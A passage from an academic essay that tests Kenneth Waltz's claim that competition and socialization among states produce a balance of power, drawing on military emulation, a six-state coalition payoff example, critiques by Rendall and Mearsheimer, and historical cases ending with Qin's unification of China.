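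Luis Schenoni and Raúl Madrid (2025), in *Por la razón o por la fuerza*, a study of how South America became internally peaceful between 1830 and 1929, trace the growth and professionalisation of its armies to an export boom as well as to the threat of international conflict. The boom gave governments the money for a proper army, which they had long lacked. A stronger army could also put down revolts, so a president might have welcomed German instructors even if his neighbours had posed no threat.

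Chile, Argentina and Brazil never fought one another after their reforms, so no war tested whether the copies worked. The Chaco War of 1932–35 did test Bolivia's copy. Hans Kundt, a German officer whom Bolivia had employed to train its army from 1911, commanded that army for part of the war. His frontal attacks failed with heavy losses, and Bolivia lost to Paraguay, which had a much smaller population and had hired French instructors. A single war is weak evidence about German training in general, but it shows how long a government can rely on a model before discovering whether it suits the country.

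### What a copy costs

Some practices are easy to understand but very hard to adopt. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the American political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how a major military innovation spreads depends on how much money it requires and how much an organisation must change to use it. Money matters less when the equipment has civilian uses and commercial producers bring down its price. An organisation adapts more easily if it spends on experiments, defines its purpose broadly and has not had decades to settle into its habits.

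Horowitz examines battle fleets, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing, combining historical cases with statistical tests. This range helps him separate the effect of financial cost from that of the difficulty of reorganising. Suicide bombing is cheap, so a shortage of money cannot explain why some groups avoided it. He finds that older militant organisations with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, tended not to adopt it, while newer groups adopted it more readily. Carriers are expensive and also require a navy to reorganise itself around aircraft, and few navies have managed both the expense and the reorganisation.

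Some major powers took far longer to copy the aircraft carrier than others had taken to copy the dreadnought. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that outclassed every earlier one, in 1906, and Germany and the United States had comparable ships in service by 1910. Both already had shipyards, gunners and admirals used to battleships. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, and the battles of 1942 left little doubt about what carriers could do. The Soviet Union had no carrier that could operate conventional jets until about 1990. China commissioned its first carrier, rebuilt from an unfinished Soviet hull, in 2012.

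Horowitz suggests that a state that cannot afford an innovation might ally with a state that has it, look for a cheap way to counter it, or stay neutral. The costs of copying can therefore lead governments to shift from internal to external balancing, or not to balance at all. Waltz's prediction that competitors will grow alike would then hold only among states rich and flexible enough to keep up.

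### Learning from rare wars

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), J. C. Sharman doubts that armies can learn reliably from war. He disputes the military revolution thesis, which Sarah Kinkel summarises in a 2019 review. According to this thesis, guns and new kinds of fortress required European rulers between 1450 and 1750 to field larger and better-trained armies, which required larger bureaucracies. Many scholars have added that constant fighting eliminated inefficient states and taught the others, until Europeans could conquer much of the world.

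Sharman disputes the link between this process and European conquest. In *Myths of military revolution*, he points out that the features of the supposed revolution were absent from European expeditions to Asia, Africa and the Americas. He argues that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded mainly by finding local allies and deferring to powerful non-Western rulers.

Sharman also argues more generally that armies have difficulty learning what works in war. A war ministry may wait decades for another major war, by which time the weapons, the enemy and most of its officers have changed. Victory also has many causes, and nobody can fight the same war again with one of them removed. Regiments and ministries also defend their existing habits. He therefore expects armies to keep or adopt many practices because they are customary or prestigious, with no general tendency towards efficiency.

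Defenders of emulation have some good answers. Governments can learn from wars they don't fight by sending observers, as they did in 1866 and 1870. Some advantages, such as that of a breech-loading rifle over a muzzle-loader, are large enough to detect even when the outcomes of wars are very noisy. Waltz's theory requires only that armies learn better than their rivals, not that they become efficient. Sharman's evidence comes from overseas expeditions, so it bears more on why Europeans conquered distant places than on whether armies in Europe were improving.

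Long wars also provide much faster feedback than Sharman's argument suggests. In 1914, European armies sent dense lines of infantry against machine guns. By 1918, after thousands of engagements in which officers could try something one month and change it the next, they were using small assault groups, closely timed artillery barrages and, on the Allied side, large numbers of tanks. But this defence works best for tactics. A government may join only two or three great coalitions in a century, so it has very little evidence about whether balancing against a rising power works.

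Successful emulation also makes it harder for states to learn from war, because once every state has adopted a practice, they can no longer compare how states fare with and without it. Before 1914 the major armies had copied so much of one another's organisation, equipment and training that they met as near-equals, and neither side's methods gave it a decisive advantage.

### Selection without death

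Constructivists hold that shared ideas shape what states want as well as how they pursue it. One of them, Alexander Wendt, distinguishes natural selection from cultural selection in *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999). In natural selection, units poorly adapted to their environment die or fail to reproduce, and better-adapted ones replace them. In cultural selection, units pass on ways of behaving through imitation and social learning, so existing units can change within a single generation.

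Wendt thinks natural selection played a role in the early history of states, when many political units disappeared, but has mattered much less since states began to recognise one another's right to exist. On this view, the Prussian staff system spread by cultural selection, as when Japanese officers wanted Prussian methods even though Prussia had not conquered Japan.

Survival determines what counts as success under natural selection, but cultural selection depends on whom the imitators regard as successful, and Wendt argues that their standards depend on ideas they share. He describes systems in which states see one another as enemies, rivals or friends. A government surrounded by enemies may admire the neighbour with the best army, while one among friends may admire the neighbour with the highest incomes, and copying that neighbour could lead to a smaller army. Imitation would then be working,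 but it would move states away from what Waltz expects.

Waltz says little about this, and critics who accept that states socialize one another have complained about it. In *Making Sense of State Socialization*, Kai Alderson (2001) proposed using "socialization" for the process by which states internalise norms that originate elsewhere in the international system. By that definition, Chicherin's good manners at Genoa do not yet count, since Lenin recommended them as a tactic. They would count once Soviet officials thought of such conduct as proper or had built it into their institutions. Buying a rival's rifles would not count at all. The definition is narrower than Waltz's, but it gives researchers something to look for besides similar behaviour.

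Cameron Thies (2010), in *State Socialization and Structural Realism*, accepts Waltz's framework and tries to supply the account of how socialization works that it lacks. He borrows from role theory, which studies the parts that people and organisations play in relation to others. A state claims a role, such as ally, neutral or regional leader, and other states accept or resist the claim. The strongest states usually have the most influence. The United States, for example, declared itself neutral in 1793 when France and Britain went to war, then spent two decades in disputes with both over the rights of a neutral. Through this kind of socialization, a state learns which roles others will let it play. A weak state may learn that others expect it to stay out of the way or to follow its powerful neighbour.

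Waltz did address speed once, writing on page 128 that nonconforming states are socialized at a pace set by the extent of their involvement in the system. He called this testable but gave no measure of involvement. Trade, shared borders and the number of rivals within reach would each be a reasonable choice, but they would often rank states differently. Britain in 1870, for example, traded worldwide but had no land border with another great power.

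## Whether selecting successful states produces balancing

If competition and socialization both worked as Waltz describes, whatever helped states succeed would become common. His conclusion about balancing follows only if a state that balances does better than a state in the same system that doesn't. Waltz's remark that the less successful must copy the others or "fall by the wayside" does not show that it does.

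A state's success has to be compared with that of other states in the same system, because those are the rivals it can lose ground to and the models it can copy. A coalition against a conqueror might make every country in Europe safer and still leave its members worse off than the countries that stayed out. Selection would then favour staying out. How serious this problem is depends on who benefits from balancing, which differs between armies and alliances.

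### Armies and alliances

A state that builds up its own strength keeps most of the benefit. Suppose a line of fortresses costs 10 and saves border provinces worth 30. The state that builds it comes out 20 ahead of an equally exposed neighbour that doesn't, and a neighbour that copies it also gains 20. Selection and imitation therefore both favour the fortresses, even if nobody understands why. The practices that states have copied most eagerly from one another, such as the Prussian general staff, are mostly ways of building up a state's own strength.

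Some of the benefit does reach other states. Habsburg garrisons in Hungary protected Bavaria and Saxony as well as Vienna from the Ottomans, which is one reason the emperors kept asking the German princes for money. But the garrisons protected Vienna above all, so the Habsburgs had good reason to pay for them even when the princes did not.

A more serious difficulty is that states can use armies for purposes other than balancing. Competition rewards strength however a state intends to use it, so selection for good armies equips possible conquerors as well as their possible victims. Half a century after helping to defeat Napoleon, the Prussian army won the wars that made Germany the strongest power on the continent.

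Copying also makes armies more alike in method, but states still differ in size. If a country of 40 million people and a country of 10 million both call up one person in a hundred, they have armies of 400,000 and 100,000. Before conscription, the smaller country might have kept up by taxing its merchants well and hiring soldiers, as the Dutch did. If the strongest state can adopt every improvement its neighbours adopt, the neighbours will need one another's help to stop it, so balancing depends heavily on whether selection also favours alliances.

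### Six states and a rising power

In a simple example, six states face a rising power. Each state that joins a coalition against it loses 10. If at least three states join, the coalition succeeds and all six gain 30, including those that stayed out. If fewer than three join, it fails and no state gains anything.

| States that join | Net result for each joiner | Net result for each abstainer |
|---|---|---|
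| None | – | 0 |
| One or two | −10 | 0 |
| Three, four or five | 20 | 30 |
| All six | 20 | – |

Whenever some states join and others abstain, the abstainers end up 10 ahead. Suppose that four states join at first. The coalition succeeds, and the joiners net 20 while the abstainers net 30. One joiner notices that the abstainers did better and copies them. The coalition still succeeds with three members, but the abstainers are still ahead, so another joiner leaves. The coalition then fails, and its two remaining members lose 10 each while the others lose nothing, so they leave too. By copying the best performers, the six states have ended up with no coalition and no gains.

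Once every state abstains, imitation cannot easily rebuild the coalition, because there is no successful joiner to copy and a state that joins alone loses 10.

A government that calculates considers what its own decision would change, instead of comparing joiners with abstainers. If fewer than two of the other five join, the coalition fails whatever this government does, and if more than two join, it succeeds anyway. The decision therefore matters only when exactly two others join, which happens with probability *p*. Joining lowers the government's payoff by 10 for certain and raises it by 30 with probability *p*, so the expected gain is 30*p* − 10, which is positive whenever *p* is greater than one third.

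When there are exactly three members, each can see that the coalition would collapse without it. A member that left would save 10 but lose 30, so three calculating members stay, even though they can see that the abstainers are doing better. Three imitators would begin to leave, because they copy whichever states are doing better.

Calculation does not guarantee a coalition, though. If a government expects nobody else to join, its chance of being decisive is zero and it should stay out, so universal abstention is also stable. If each of the other five joins independently with probability *q*, the chance that exactly two do so is 10*q*²(1 − *q*)³. This chance peaks at about 0.35 and exceeds one third only when *q* is between roughly 0.34 and 0.46, so a government that merely guesses at its neighbours' intentions will rarely find joining worthwhile. But if two neighbours have signed a treaty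 and the other three have declared themselves neutral, it knows that its own signature will be decisive. Diplomacy can therefore make joining worthwhile by revealing other governments' intentions, a role that has no counterpart among Waltz's shoe shops.

Joining could be more attractive than the example suggests. States benefit unequally, and one on the rising power's border may gain so much from stopping it that it would bear the whole burden alone. A coalition can also reward its members, as when Prussia gained the Rhineland and a large part of Saxony in the settlement of 1815. If such spoils were worth 15 to each joiner, joiners would net 35 against the abstainers' 30, and imitation would spread joining. But spoils go to whoever is on the winning side at the end, so they can just as well attract states to a conqueror who looks likely to win.

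States might also learn from their own past instead of from their neighbours. If a member's departure breaks up the coalition, its result falls from 20 to zero, and it could conclude that leaving was a mistake. But learning this would require another war fairly soon, against a similar enemy and with much the same partners, and great coalitions are too rare for that.

Waltz's account of what states care about makes his problem worse. He argues in his 1979 book (pp. 105–106) that a state considering cooperation worries about whether others will gain more than it does. By that standard, the joiner's 20 is a poor result, because it leaves the joiner 10 behind each abstainer.

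### What helps the group

Rendall recounts that biologists made a similar mistake. Until the 1960s, naturalists commonly explained traits such as altruism by pointing out that groups with altruistic members did better than other groups. Critics replied that, within any group, selfish animals should survive and breed more successfully than altruists, so selfishness would spread even while it harmed the group.

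Rendall accuses Waltz, and the economists whose reasoning Waltz borrowed, of overlooking this. In his argument, the group is the state and the individuals are the people inside it, like a firm and its employees. A firm does well if its staff work long hours for low pay and never leave for a rival, but an employee who looks after himself may get further than his loyal colleagues. Waltz rejects theories that expect states to risk their survival for the sake of world peace, yet he assumes that leaders will put national security first, even when they could lose office by doing so. He dismissed the worry that domestic pressure might push new nuclear states into risky policies, on the ground that hardy survivors such as Saddam Hussein would not commit suicide. Rendall answers that a leader who needs risky policies to keep his support will adopt them or lose his place to someone who does.

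The six-state example has the same structure, with the state system as the group and each state as an individual. A successful coalition saves the whole system from a hegemon, but the states that contribute to it do worse than the others.

Selection between groups can sometimes outweigh selection within them. In a hypothetical case, two regions have six states each. Three states in the first region join a coalition, which succeeds, and no state in the second region joins one. The three joiners gain an average of 20. The other three states in their region gain 30 each, but the six in the second region gain nothing, so the nine abstainers average only 10. If each state's practices then spread in proportion to its gains, joining falls from 50 percent to 40 percent of states in the first region but rises from 25 percent to 40 percent across both regions, because the second region contributes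 nothing to the next generation.

So balancing could spread if systems of balancers outlasted and replaced the others. For that to continue, new systems would have to keep forming and differ in how many balancers they contained. Otherwise joining would continue to decline inside every surviving system, as it did in the successful region.

History offers far too few state systems for competition between them to select for balancing. The well-documented ones, such as the Greek city-states and Renaissance Italy, were not always separate from their neighbours, and since the nineteenth century a single system has covered the whole world. Europe escaped conquest by a single ruler and went on to dominate much of the globe, which a defender of Waltz could cite as evidence of such selection. But that happened only once and had many possible causes, and Europeans exported weapons and administrators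 more readily than the habit of joining coalitions.

Selection between systems may not favour balancing either. A region that falls to a hegemon becomes an empire, which may be better placed than a divided region to conquer its neighbours. Rome, for example, subdued Italy and then absorbed the Hellenistic kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean, which had held one another in check for about a century.

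### Why great powers might be expansionist

Interstate competition may select for something other than balancing, and Rendall thinks that among great powers it selects for expansion. He argues that survival alone is an easy test, since countries as different as Norway, Niger and North Korea all pass it. Becoming and remaining a great power is much harder, so he measures fitness by expected influence over international relations.

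A state's influence can differ from its power. Between the world wars the United States had far more power than influence because it left much of its strength unused. Rendall's definition also counts effects that states never intended. It includes the word "expected" to avoid a circular argument. Fitness is a tendency to do well, so one lucky victory does not show that a state is fit. Similarly, a slow gazelle is not fitter than a fast one just because a lion happened to catch the fast one.

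Influence also includes the effect of being copied. Nationalism helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe. Germans then took up nationalism too, and a united Germany eventually eclipsed France. Rendall concludes that nationalism both raised and lowered French influence. Selection concerns how far the trait itself spreads, and nationalism spread very far.

Rendall notes that states have often had to expand to become great powers. Those that stop seeking influence once they are safe tend to lose that status, as Sweden did. Coal, steel and efficient institutions help a state to rise, but he thinks states' aims best explain risky behaviour. Extreme nationalism led Germany and Japan to mobilise more of their resources in the 1930s than their rivals did. The United States had the means of a great power by the end of the nineteenth century but did not fully use them until the 1940s, when it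 acquired an ideology and institutions to match.

None of these states had to pursue influence for its own sake. Rendall cites the economist Joseph Schumpeter's remark that a seventh-century Arab would have said he fought because God willed it. Rendall compares the great powers to gamblers at a casino's top tables. A visitor can explain their huge bets without knowing why each of them came, because nobody reaches those tables without being willing to stake a lot. The great powers at any given time are likewise mostly states whose beliefs made them ready to gamble.

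Waltz would reply that this kind of gambling destroys the states that try it. Waltz's *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) treats power as a useful means and argues that states run risks by having too much of it as well as too little. A state that grows too strong provokes the others to combine against it. But this reply to Rendall assumes what selection was supposed to explain, because expansion is punished only if enough other states are willing to take on the burden of punishing it. Rendall allows for the possibility that expansion succeeds at first and fails later. German and Japanese nationalism increased those countries' influence in the short run, but eventually surrounded them with enemies and led to their defeat.

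Rendall himself raises a difficulty for the theory. If competition rewards influence, helping a conqueror should often be a good bet. Bavaria allied with Napoleon in 1805 and received territory and a royal crown. It changed sides in October 1813, just before Napoleon's defeat at Leipzig, and kept the crown and much of the land. Most of the Bavarian troops who marched to Russia in 1812 never came back, but as a state Bavaria did well out of the alliance. The theory therefore has to explain why more states don't do the same.

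Rendall attributes balancing to domestic politics. Most people value what they have more than what they might gain, so they reward leaders who resist aggressors, not leaders who join them for a share of the spoils. Democracy strengthens this tendency, because citizens who bear the burden of war in money and lives are reluctant to fight for influence. Competition for office therefore pushes great powers towards security, even though competition between states pushes them towards expansion. Which pressure is stronger varies. European monarchs long avoided nationalism because it threatened their legitimacy, although it would have strengthened their armies. By the late nineteenth century governments had learned to use nationalism to win support at home, so both kinds of competition encouraged it. Rendall connects this with the two world wars.

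Rendall thinks that higher productivity has kept democracies from losing out to dictatorships, even when the democracies pass up opportunities to expand that the dictatorships take. He compares democracies with worker-managed firms, whose members share the earnings and so have reason to work hard and to make sure their colleagues do too. The Soviet Union competed harder than the Western democracies in the Cold War, but from a smaller economic base.

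On this account, states resist aggressors because of how leaders win and keep office, a cause Waltz deliberately left out of his theory. It is also hard to apply to the coalitions against Louis XIV and Napoleon, which formed when few Europeans could vote. Rendall does say that every state seeks security to some extent because its people are vulnerable, but that is too general to predict when a king would join a coalition. Even voters who care about security may prefer that another country's army provide it. An electorate like the abstainers in the six-state example would punish a leader for bandwagoning and also for paying the 10.

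### Fear and calculation

Waltz could most simply reply that governments look ahead. A king who sees his neighbour conquer a third country can start looking for allies without having copied anyone or survived an earlier round of selection. Waltz suggests as much on page 118, where he mentions fear of the consequences. Foresight is then a third way to produce a balance of power, alongside competition and socialization. In the six-state example, it can hold a coalition together where imitation would break it up.

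Under this reply, the balance is still an unintended result, which is the most striking part of Waltz's claim. Three governments that join because each expects to be decisive are all pursuing their own 20.

But accepting this reply means giving up the claim that the process works even if no one understands it. When a shoe shop chooses a bad site, only that shop closes, but a government that misjudges a rising power may bring down the coalition that five other states rely on. Balancing then depends on enough governments calculating competently at the right time.

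Waltz maintained that deterrence works through fear and does not depend on rationality. Governments may find it easier to respond to fear than to calculate, but fear alone does not determine whether they arm, look for allies, hide or submit. Prussia made peace with revolutionary France in 1795 and stayed neutral for more than ten years while others fought. When it went to war in 1806, Austria had already made peace and the Russian army was too far away to help at Jena.

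Whether a government balances also depends on what it expects other governments to do. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, points out that scholars of international relations have traditionally expected states to balance, while practitioners have long expected them to bandwagon. He quotes Jack Snyder's observation that imperial strategists have mostly feared falling dominoes. A government that shares this fear will expect its neighbours to join the stronger side. It will therefore see almost no chance of being decisive itself, and will calculate that it should stay out.

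### Mearsheimer's objection

Mearsheimer (2009), in *Reckless States and Realism*, questions the competence of states most forcefully. He is the best-known offensive realist, meaning he thinks great powers often gain security by expanding. He separates Waltz's account of how sensible states would behave from Waltz's refusal to assume that states are sensible. In that account, sensible states would keep their position, balance against threats and not seek hegemony, and there would be little conflict. Mearsheimer argues that Waltz could not assume states are sensible because, by Waltz's standards, history is full of foolish great powers, including every state that has tried to dominate Europe.

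Mearsheimer argues that this refusal leaves the theory unable to explain what particular states do, as Waltz readily admitted, and makes it unreliable about outcomes, which Waltz thought it could explain. He reasons that outcomes result largely from what the great powers do, so if many of them misread threats, some will balance late, some will not balance at all, and some will join the aggressor. A state can be reckless by neglecting its defences as well as by attacking its neighbours.

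Mearsheimer gives examples of great powers failing to balance. The other great powers did not combine against Prussia between 1862 and 1870, while it won three wars and changed the distribution of power in Europe. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to balance effectively against Germany in the 1930s. A coalition did eventually defeat Hitler, as Waltz could point out, but Mearsheimer argues that Germany would have controlled much of Europe, including France, if Hitler had not invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and that the invasion nearly succeeded. He also cites Stephen Van Evera's list of states that achieved hegemony because no effective coalition formed, which includes Rome, Qin in ancient China and the United States in the western hemisphere.

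The formation of the 1941 coalition supports Mearsheimer more than he claims. The Soviet Union entered the war against Germany because Germany attacked it. The United States was already arming Britain, but Germany declared war on it in December. The two strongest members of the coalition became full belligerents through Hitler's decisions, so their entry is weak evidence that states can be relied on to balance in time.

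Mearsheimer's third consequence is that even sensible states may act aggressively. A cautious government in a world of reckless ones cannot be sure that deterrence will work or that its allies will help, so its best protection is to become strong enough not to need allies. It may therefore seek a large advantage over its rivals, take risks to preserve it, and even consider attacking a rising power early. Mearsheimer suggests that a preventive war against Germany in 1936 would have been better than what followed. Such policies would alarm other states and make them more aggressive. Doubts about external balancing would thus drive states to build up their own strength well beyond what is usually called balancing.

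Waltz has a partial defence. His theory does not assume that all great powers are foolish, and Mearsheimer concedes in a note that some must be shrewd for coalitions to form. In the six-state example, three shrewd states are enough, provided they can recognise one another. The defence is weaker if one of the three is foolish, or if the others suspect it is, because each member's contribution is then more likely to be wasted.

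According to Mearsheimer, Waltz never claimed that socialization would gradually make states more sensible, and at a conference in 2008 Waltz remarked that state learning was "not impressive". Mearsheimer adds that where reckless states are common, socialization might spread recklessness. He concludes that Waltz's theory is most valuable as advice about how states should behave.

He himself prefers to assume that states usually act rationally, but this assumption also has problems. Rendall considers it preposterous to treat Hitler's foreign policy as a rational attempt to make Germany more secure. He also doubts that states with rational leaders would themselves act rationally, because what is good for a ruler may be bad for the country. A state can therefore fail to act with foresight even when everyone in its government calculates well.

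### Passing the buck and following allies to war

Waltz recognised that states with many potential partners go wrong in two opposite ways. They may pass the buck, leaving others to stop a rising power. Or they may tie themselves so closely to an ally that they follow it into a war of its own making. Christensen and Snyder (1990) call this chain-ganging in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*. Waltz saw buck-passing before the Second World War and chain-ganging before the First. In 1914 Germany felt it had to support Austria-Hungary because it would otherwise be alone in the middle of Europe, and Russia felt the same about France.

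Abstainers in the six-state example pass the buck to save 10. Christensen and Snyder mention a further motive: a state that stands aside while its rivals exhaust one another may end up stronger than all of them. Some British and French leaders in the 1930s could hope that Germany and the Soviet Union would fight each other to a standstill. Neither motive arises when there are only two great powers, because no third state is strong enough to oppose one of them in the other's place.

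Christensen and Snyder ask how the system can socialize states if it encourages two opposite mistakes equally. A government would learn from 1914 to keep its distance from allies, but from 1939 to stand by them. They answer that which mistake states make depends on both the number of great powers and whether governments believe attackers or defenders have the advantage.

If governments think attack is easy, they expect an ally under attack to collapse quickly unless they rush to its aid. Each state in the six-state example would therefore think its help is decisive. If the states instead thought defence was easy, each would expect the others to hold out without it, and even a victorious aggressor to emerge exhausted.

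Before 1914 most European officers believed that attackers had the advantage. France was afraid of facing Germany alone, and after the 1911 crisis over Morocco it resolved to tighten its alliance with Russia on almost any terms. When Austria-Hungary mobilised part of its army in November 1912, the French war minister, Alexandre Millerand, complained to the Russian military attaché that Russia was responding too weakly. Raymond Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that France would go to war if Russia did. By 1938, statesmen who remembered the trenches expected another slow war in which defenders would hold their ground. Britain and France thought they could wait, and Stalin announced in March 1939 that the Soviet Union would not take risks for other countries' benefit.

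Both beliefs were almost exactly wrong, according to Christensen and Snyder, because defence was strong in 1914 and attack had become much easier by the late 1930s. They offer two possible reasons for these errors. Soldiers, who tend to prefer attacking, had more freedom from civilian control before 1914 than in the 1930s. Governments also judged by the most recent major wars, so they expected quick victories after the short wars of the nineteenth century and stalemate after the long war of 1914–18. If the second reason is right, socialization made governments worse at foresight, because the lessons they had correctly learned from one war did not apply to the next.

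Christensen and Snyder consider other explanations for the difference between the two periods. One is that distrust kept capitalist France and the communist Soviet Union from cooperating against Hitler, but republican France had allied with the tsar. Another is that the new states of Eastern Europe separated the Soviet Union from Germany, but Stalin still stood aside after September 1939, when the two countries shared a border. Christensen and Snyder found little evidence that statesmen avoided tight alliances because they blamed them for the war in 1914, but they say this question was not a major focus of their research.

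Two wars cannot establish a general rule, especially as Germany was the main challenger in both. Stalin's policy also looks at least as much like bandwagoning for profit as buck-passing. His pact with Hitler in August 1939 gave him a free hand in eastern Poland and most of the Baltic region. He took these territories within a year and held them until Germany invaded in June 1941.

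## What past and simulated state systems show

Most of the evidence for the balance of power comes from modern Europe, but Waltz claimed that it held much more widely. He wrote in 1993 that hegemony leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate", and he had earlier cited ancient China as a case where free competition made the competitors alike.

### Eight systems beyond modern Europe

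*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tests that claim in eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years. The cases are Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities facing Persia, the Greek states as Rome approached, northern India before and during the Mauryan empire, China up to 221 BC, Rome's own expansion, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. A companion volume, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), sets out the cases and the method.

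Kaufman and colleagues class a system as mainly hierarchical if one unit achieves political and military domination over most of it, and as balanced if it has two or more great powers, none of them dominant. They require only domination of most of the system because, if hegemony meant control of every unit, no system would have qualified and the theory could not have failed. Even the Roman Empire had the Parthians on its eastern border and German tribes on its northern one.

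A stricter definition counts a state as balancing only if it tries to check a power that might come to dominate the whole system. Around 734 BC, for example, the kings of Israel and Damascus attacked King Ahaz of Judah, who appealed to Assyria for help. Ahaz was resisting the neighbours who threatened him most, but he was also helping the strongest state in the region to grow, so under this definition he was bandwagoning. Assyria took Damascus in 732 and destroyed the kingdom of Israel about ten years later. Judah, which had joined the stronger side, became a vassal but outlived both by more than a century, though the case of one small kingdom proves little.

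Hegemony was a repeated outcome in the eight cases. That alone would refute a theory that predicts balance everywhere, but Kaufman and colleagues thought it would be unfair to consider only outcomes, because states might have armed, allied and copied one another just as Waltz says and still lost. So they also looked at what states did before they were conquered. An empire at the end of a period shows that no balance survived, but not whether competition and socialization were at work beforehand.

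*The End of Balance-of-Power Theory?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni 2009) contested the study, and the researchers replied. The results of any such test depend heavily on where a system begins and ends. Rome dominated Italy by about 264 BC but needed at least another century to dominate the Mediterranean. If the system stretches to Iran, Rome and Parthia faced each other for more than 250 years, and neither could destroy the other. The results also depend on the dates chosen. Assyria was at its largest around 640 BC, and by 609 the Medes and Babylonians had destroyed it. A defender of Waltz can say that the balance came back, but a critic can reply that this happened only after Assyria had dominated the region for about a century, and that most of the states it had absorbed did not recover.

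The eight systems are also not a random sample, and several are famous because an empire arose there. This would be a serious fault in a study of how common hegemony is. It matters less for testing a claim about all the centuries we can contemplate, because a single clear exception would refute it.

### Copying too late and balancing against the wrong state

If Waltz is right about emulation, states should copy the leading power's methods more eagerly as the danger of hegemony grows. Kaufman and colleagues expect those who would lose from a reform to delay it, as happened with the abolition of purchased army commissions in Britain.

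Delay in copying a rival's army does more harm when the rival can draw resources from the land it conquers. Suppose a ruler has found a way to tax and recruit in the provinces he takes. A state that copies his army 20 years late faces a larger opponent than the one it set out to match, because he has taken several more provinces since then. If conquered land drains its new owner instead, the same delay does little harm. Kaufman and colleagues therefore expect hegemony to be easier where conquerors can add the resources of the conquered to their own, which depends a good deal on how well they administer conquered territory.

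States can also balance actively and still help create a hegemon. When several powers are ambitious, it is hard to tell which poses the greatest danger, and a government may reasonably fear a weaker neighbour more than a stronger state across the sea. In 201 and 200 BC, Pergamum and Rhodes asked Rome to protect them from Philip V of Macedon. Rome defeated Philip in 197 and the Seleucid king Antiochus III a few years later, and in 168 it abolished the Macedonian monarchy. Rome soon stripped Rhodes of its mainland territories. Rhodes had sought help against a nearby power, as a balancing state should, and in doing so helped Rome come to dominate the Mediterranean.

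A system may escape this fate if new powers keep entering it. Kaufman and colleagues cite the argument that Europe kept its balance partly because Russia and the United States, on its edges, joined in opposing the states at its centre. They add that an expanding empire can itself create new powers, since tribes on its border have reason to copy it and form their own states. Socialization then supports a balance, but only while there are still groups outside the system to socialize.

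Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reviewed four books on the subject and concluded that balance is not the normal condition of international relations. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a Duck of Minerva blog post about the review, he added that one could still defend a weak version of the theory, but only by separating Waltz's mechanisms from the outcomes Waltz expected from them. On that view, competition and socialization might be real and still lead to an empire, as they apparently did in China.

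### China before its unification

Hui (2004), in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, compares the Chinese state system of 656–221 BC with the European one of 1495–1815. In both, feudal authority gave way to territorial states that fought constantly, exchanged envoys and formed coalitions. But Europe still had five great powers in 1815, while China had one ruler in 221 BC. Hui warns against treating either result as normal and the other as a deviation, and asks why each system did not end as the other did.

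For more than three centuries, the Chinese state system behaved much as Waltz would expect. Qi led an alliance that checked Chu, the strong southern state, in 656 BC. Jin checked Chu again in 632, and their two camps struggled inconclusively until they made peace in 546. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, but Qin, in the far west, helped Chu drive the invaders out. Wu's neighbour Yue conquered Wu in 473. Jin's leading clans divided it into Han, Wei and Zhao in 453. Wei became the strongest of the new states and attacked Zhao and later Han, but Qi intervened and defeated it both times.

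The European half of Hui's comparison covers 320 years. An observer of China over a period of the same length, from 656 to 336 BC, would have seen five strong states seek dominance and decline, and could have confidently concluded that the balance of power prevents domination. But by 336 Qin, which later conquered the other states, had already been reforming itself for 20 years.

### Reforms borrowed from a victor

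Before 356 Qin was not among the strongest states. Between 419 and 385 it had lost strategic land on the west bank of the Yellow River to Wei. Its reforms then followed programmes that other states had tried, above all Wei's. Qin's copying of the state that had defeated it is a very clear case of the emulation Waltz describes.

Qin copied more thoroughly than any other state. It removed the nobility from government and appointed officials on merit. It divided the country into prefectures, counties, townships and villages, which let the court reach individual households. Every registered man received land and paid heavy taxes on what he grew. Conscription was universal. Soldiers could win land, honours and servants for victories, or suffer torture and death for desertion.

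After these reforms, Qin was stronger and also started wars more often. Hui counts 161 wars involving great powers between 656 and 357, of which Qin started 11. It started 51 of the 95 such wars between 356 and 221. Its rate rose from about one war every 27 years to about one every two and a half.

Hui uses the term "self-strengthening reforms" rather than Waltz's "internal balancing" because Waltz's term assumes that a state builds up its strength to resist someone. Such strength can serve conquest as well as defence, as Prussia's did, and some of Qin's reforms were more useful to a conqueror than to a defender. An army fighting far from home needs a steady supply of grain, and a conqueror needs officials to collect taxes in the provinces it has taken. Qin could turn a captured district into a prefecture, whose taxes and conscripts then supported the next campaign.

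### Six states against Qin

Qin's rivals knew about external balancing. From the 330s, their diplomats promoted *hezong*, a strategy of uniting weaker states against a stronger one. But Qin started 51 wars and won 47 of them, and its rivals responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances. The other three beat it, but not badly enough to stop its rise.

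The other six states also fought one another, and 27 of the 95 great-power wars were attacks among them. Each of these wars weakened two potential coalition members and gave Qin a chance to seize land from a state whose army was busy elsewhere. The six states' behavior was at least partly reasonable, because Qi was the greater threat for decades and Qin did not catch up with it until 288. Four years later, an alliance that included Qin crushed Qi. This was the most successful balancing of the period, but it removed the state best able to hold Qin back.

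The fall of Qi also shows how tempting a collapsing power is to its neighbours. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, which examines three past systems with three great powers each, argues that when one power suddenly declines, the other two have a strong incentive to race to seize what is left of it. In one of its cases, China's Three Kingdoms period, Wei invaded Shu in AD 263, and Wu sent troops to relieve Shu, its ally. When Shu surrendered, Wu attacked a Shu garrison that was still holding out. Wu fell in 280.

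Qin was also good at preventing and breaking up alliances. In 312 it faced Qi and Chu together. Its king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about a third of a mile) to abandon Qi. Chu accepted, but Qin handed over only six *li*. The furious king of Chu launched two badly planned attacks on Qin and lost both, and Qi did not intervene. In 247 an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, pushed Qin's army back. Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. His king dismissed him, and the last effective coalition broke up.

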